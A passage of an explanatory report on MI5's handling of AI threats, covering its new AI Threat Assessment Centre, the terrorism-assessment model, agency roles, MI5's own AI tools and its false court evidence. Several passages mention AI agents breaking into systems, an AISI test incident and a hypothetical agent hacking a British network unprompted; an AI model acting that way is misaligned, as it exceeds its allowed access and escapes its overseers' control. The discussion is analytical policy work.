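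McCallum's motives are another reason for suspicion. Morning Star's *Spook season with McCallum* (2024) urged readers to be "doubly suspicious" of unelected officials who make politically charged speeches, and mocked him for relying on evidence too sensitive to share. It was about Russia and Iran, where outsiders do have to take much of what MI5 says on trust. Loss of control is unusual among the threats he describes because most of the evidence about it is public. It comes from AI companies and AISI, and readers can assess the July test without MI5's secret information. The companies have their own motives, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise its power. That is a reason to distrust their predictions, but it hardly explains why they would publish embarrassing accounts of their agents breaking into things.

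McCallum's caution is a fair reply to the charge of hype, as far as it goes. In his 2025 speech he acknowledged the danger of scaremongering before anyone could accuse him of it, and he claimed very little. But he said only that something "may" happen and gave no date, so his warning can never be proved wrong, even if no AI system has escaped human control by 2040. The NCSC, also a British security body, did better when it called large-scale AI-assisted attacks on old infrastructure "likely" by 2028, because people will be able to check that forecast. McCallum has offered nothing comparable on loss of control.

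Other British officials have since used stronger language. In December 2026 the head of MI6 warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, according to Associated Press. AFP's *Could AI escape human control?* lists human control among the things she said AI could threaten. Her warning adds little independent support to McCallum's, since the two agencies work closely and probably draw on much the same assessments. But she also asked developers to open their laboratories and technologies to testing and to keep humans involved in all key decisions.

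## What is MI5 doing about AI, and how far can outsiders judge it?

MI5's main response to AI is the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which will advise the whole government on how serious AI threats are. McCallum announced it in October 2026. MI5 also uses AI in its own investigations and advises companies on protecting their technology. Outsiders can see little of this work, and MI5 recently gave false evidence to courts, so they have to rely heavily on the few bodies that can inspect what MI5 does.

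### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

According to Constantin, AITAC sits inside MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency (NCA), which pursues serious and organised crime. AISI staff know what the models can do, NCSC staff know how attackers get into British networks, and NCA staff know how criminals adopt new tools.

Khanna (2026) reports in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* that the centre will produce "all-source" assessments, which combine every kind of evidence available, from agents' reports and intercepted messages to published research. Suppose an informant hears an extremist boast that a chatbot has taught him to make a poison. That report is alarming on its own, but MI5 might hold messages showing what he asked, AISI could put the same questions to the model, and a chemist could check whether the answers work. Together, this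 evidence might show that the boast was empty or that the danger went well beyond one man.

When journalists asked how AITAC would work, McCallum said it would give government "a single version of the truth", according to Politico Europe, as cited by Constantin. Without it, a department trying to attract AI companies to Britain might play down a danger that the Home Office plays up, and a minister would have to choose between their papers without the expertise to do so.

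Reuters, Constantin and Khanna did not say in their reports of the launch how many people work at AITAC, what it costs, whether its analysts can examine models before release or whether it will publish anything. Ten analysts who read other people's test results could do much less than a hundred who can experiment on models themselves. Official accounts are unlikely to reveal the cost, because the government publishes one combined budget for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

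### How far the terrorism model fits

MI5 housed two similar centres before AITAC, one for terrorism and one for state threats, as Constantin notes. The terrorism centre, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), was set up in 2003. Its analysts come from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments. They read the same intelligence and agree on an assessment, but leave investigations to others. JTAC is best known for setting the national threat level, which has five steps from low to critical. "Severe", the second highest, means an attack is highly likely. JTAC sets the level independently of ministers, after weighing the available intelligence, what terrorists can do, what they intend and how soon they might act.

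This method can fail. In May 2005 JTAC lowered the threat level, and less than two months later suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later concluded that the decision had not been unreasonable given the intelligence at the time. The levels were secret until the government began publishing them in 2006, so people can now at least compare JTAC's judgement with what happens next.

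JTAC's approach works fairly well for misuse of AI. Analysts can still ask who wants to attack and when, and the main new question is how much an AI model would help the attacker. The approach suits loss of control much less well, because nobody can recruit an informant inside an AI system, and the system may cause harm without any intention for analysts to discover. They would have to look at what access companies give their AI agents, how the agents behave in tests and how quickly staff notice a problem.

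Private companies hold most of that information. MI5 can ask for a warrant to search a suspect's phone in Leeds, but it has no similar power over an unreleased model in California. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions partnerships with leading AI laboratories. These help, but a laboratory can still withhold information. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach months late, and AITAC could learn of a British case just as late.

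AI is easier to assess than terrorism in one respect. AISI can run a model through a scenario many times under slightly different conditions, as it did when it replayed its own July 2026 incident, whereas JTAC's analysts cannot rerun a terrorist plot. AISI's results go out of date quickly, though, because a company can release a more capable model the next week.

### Who does what

| Body | Its part in dealing with AI threats |
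|---|---|
| MI5 | Investigates people in the UK who misuse AI, advises companies on theft and spying, and houses AITAC |
| MI6 | Gathers intelligence abroad, which can include foreign states' plans for AI |
| GCHQ | Gathers intelligence from communications and, through the NCSC, advises on cyber defence |
| AISI | Tests advanced models and studies their risks |
| NCA | Pursues serious and organised criminals, including those who use AI |

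AISI concentrates on serious risks with security implications, according to a government statement on the UK Parliament website. It looks at whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The statement also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

These roles are clearest when a person is to blame. If a terrorist in Birmingham plans an attack with a chatbot, MI5 and the police investigate. If a foreign state's hackers use AI to break into a water company, the NCSC can help the company while GCHQ and MI6 try to find out who ordered it. It is less clear who would take charge if a company's AI agent broke into a British network with nobody directing it. AISI could study the model, but it does not investigate crimes. AITAC might give ministers an agreed account of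 what had happened, but they would still need another body to respond.

The agencies also differ in what they say publicly. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of MI6, 15 December 2025*, given two months after McCallum's first warning about autonomous AI, Metreweli (2025) spoke about keeping the UK safe as the rules of conflict change. By December 2026 the head of MI6 was using stronger language than McCallum and asking developers to accept outside testing. In his 2025 speech, McCallum asked nothing specific of AI developers. GCHQ, through the NCSC, has concentrated on cyberattacks and, unlike McCallum, has put a date on its forecast.

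### MI5's own use of AI

In 2025 McCallum gave two examples of how MI5 uses AI. AI can search the images MI5 has collected for one that shows a gun. It can also search large volumes of messages between suspects for a phrase that reveals an assassination plot.

A tool like this can save a great deal of work even if most of its alerts are false. If ten images in a million show a gun, a tool that spots nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will leave officers with about 1,009 images to check instead of a million. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged images will show a gun. But if officers check only the flagged images, they will miss the tenth gun.

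McCallum said MI5 uses these tools "ethically and responsibly", but he gave no error rates and did not explain how officers check the results. If someone complained to a tribunal, the judges might ask why MI5 had picked out that person's message from millions. MI5 would need good records to answer, and it recently had to apologise for its record keeping.

### What he asks of companies and the public

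McCallum wants others to share the work of protecting the country. "We can't rely solely on investigating and disrupting," he said in 2025. He directed companies to the National Protective Security Authority, a part of MI5 that advises on protecting supply chains, intellectual property and buildings, and to an NCSC toolkit for defending against cyberattacks. The authority had also just published advice on judging whether an online job offer is too good to be true. An AI laboratory could use all of this to protect its models from spies, but the advice he described doesn't cover how to train a model safely or when to release it.

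In 2026 McCallum called for a "team of teams", which Farah Pandith takes to mean a whole-of-society response. In her Council on Foreign Relations article, she singles out AI companies and social media platforms among those with a part to play, and welcomes AITAC as a creative response to a fast-changing threat. But the phrase "team of teams" leaves unclear what an AI company has to do and who would compel it if it refused.

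### Motives and disagreement

Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, is suspicious of its motives. He argues that part of its primary mission is to survive "in a cutthroat public spending environment". According to his headline, MI5 is also "woefully underprepared" for the next foreign terror threat. If so, AITAC could be taking attention away from a more pressing problem. But MI5 needs some AI expertise even to deal with terrorists, since it has caught some trying to use AI. A budget motive also wouldn't make AITAC's assessments wrong. Without a figure for AITAC's cost, outsiders can't tell how much it takes from other work.

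Adler also offers some evidence of McCallum's independence. In the week of the 2026 speech, a podcast interview with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, included claims about the effect of Russian propaganda on the Brexit referendum. McCallum remarked that the Russian trolls, who "didn't appear to do all that much", would be delighted to be on the front pages again. It was the closest Adler had seen an MI5 chief come to publicly rebuking a sitting Prime Minister. A Director General willing to do that may also be willing to tell ministers that an AI threat is smaller or larger than they think.

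Wanting "a single version of the truth" is risky because an agreed assessment can hide a disagreement that ministers need to know about. Suppose AISI's experts on AI models put the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack within two years at 20 percent, and MI5's experts on terrorists put it at 2 percent. They might agree to call it "highly unlikely". A minister reading that would not learn that one estimate was ten times the other.

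The British government has failed to convey caveats before. In 2004, Lord Butler's review of intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that the government's published dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough. American intelligence estimates sometimes record which agencies disagree and why. AITAC could do the same and still spare ministers from reading competing papers.

### The false evidence

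MI5 has given outsiders good reason not to rely on its word alone. It employed a neo-Nazi informant, known in court as Agent X, who abused his partner. MI5 maintained in sworn testimony that it had neither confirmed nor denied that he was an informant, as is its policy for all informants, but an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that he was one (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*).

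MI5 gave false evidence to three courts. Two flawed reviews then cleared it of deliberate wrongdoing, according to the BBC's *MI5 false evidence was a serious failing, Cooper says*. In July 2025 the High Court called for a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson. The court also found that evidence from MI5's third most senior officer had been neither fair nor accurate. The Prime Minister ordered the investigation that September, according to *Survivor of abuse by MI5 agent wins damages settlement* by the Centre for Women's Justice, whose lawyers represented Beth.

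In his October 2025 speech, McCallum accepted that the courts had "justly criticised" MI5 and said a secret agency has an extra duty to get its evidence right. MI5 settled Beth's claim in March 2026 without admitting liability. In *Director General MI5 Statement*, McCallum (2026) apologised to her for relying on incorrect evidence and for poor record keeping, and said MI5 had begun a programme to improve its records.

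In July 2026 a further report found that MI5 had misled the courts, and the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight, Lawless reports. In November the High Court decided that contempt proceedings would not be in the public interest, according to Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). The police could still refer the case to prosecutors if they thought they had enough evidence of a crime. McCallum apologised again, for "serious failures".

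The case was about an informant, so it is not evidence that MI5 exaggerates threats. But it is a reason to be cautious about secret assessments, because MI5 held to a wrong account for years, and the truth came out because a journalist outside the service knew what the officer had said. If AITAC makes a wrong judgement about AI in private, there may be no outsider who knows enough to correct it. If it published the test results behind its judgements where it safely could, university researchers could look for mistakes.

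### Who can look inside

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects how MI5 uses surveillance and informants, and its inspectors can read secret files. They examined the Agent X files in 2022 and found "serious failings" in how MI5 had managed him, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings' by MI5*. They also concluded that MI5 had departed from its policy of neither confirming nor denying. MI5 disagreed, but IPCO says MI5 now accepts their conclusion. Inspectors can therefore catch MI5's mistakes, but they depend on the material MI5 gives them. The BBC reported that MI5 gave them false evidence too in this case.

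People who think an intelligence agency has wronged them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can hear evidence in secret. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, can see classified material and examines the agencies' spending, policies and past operations.

IPCO and the tribunal mostly check whether MI5 has acted lawfully. An AITAC assessment could be lawful but wrong about AI, and neither body would have an obvious reason to examine it. The parliamentary committee is better placed to do so. It can ask what AITAC costs, which models its analysts can examine and how often their earlier judgements proved right. But its members are politicians, who would need technical advice to judge the answers. AISI would be the natural source of that advice, but it also supplies some of AITAC's experts.
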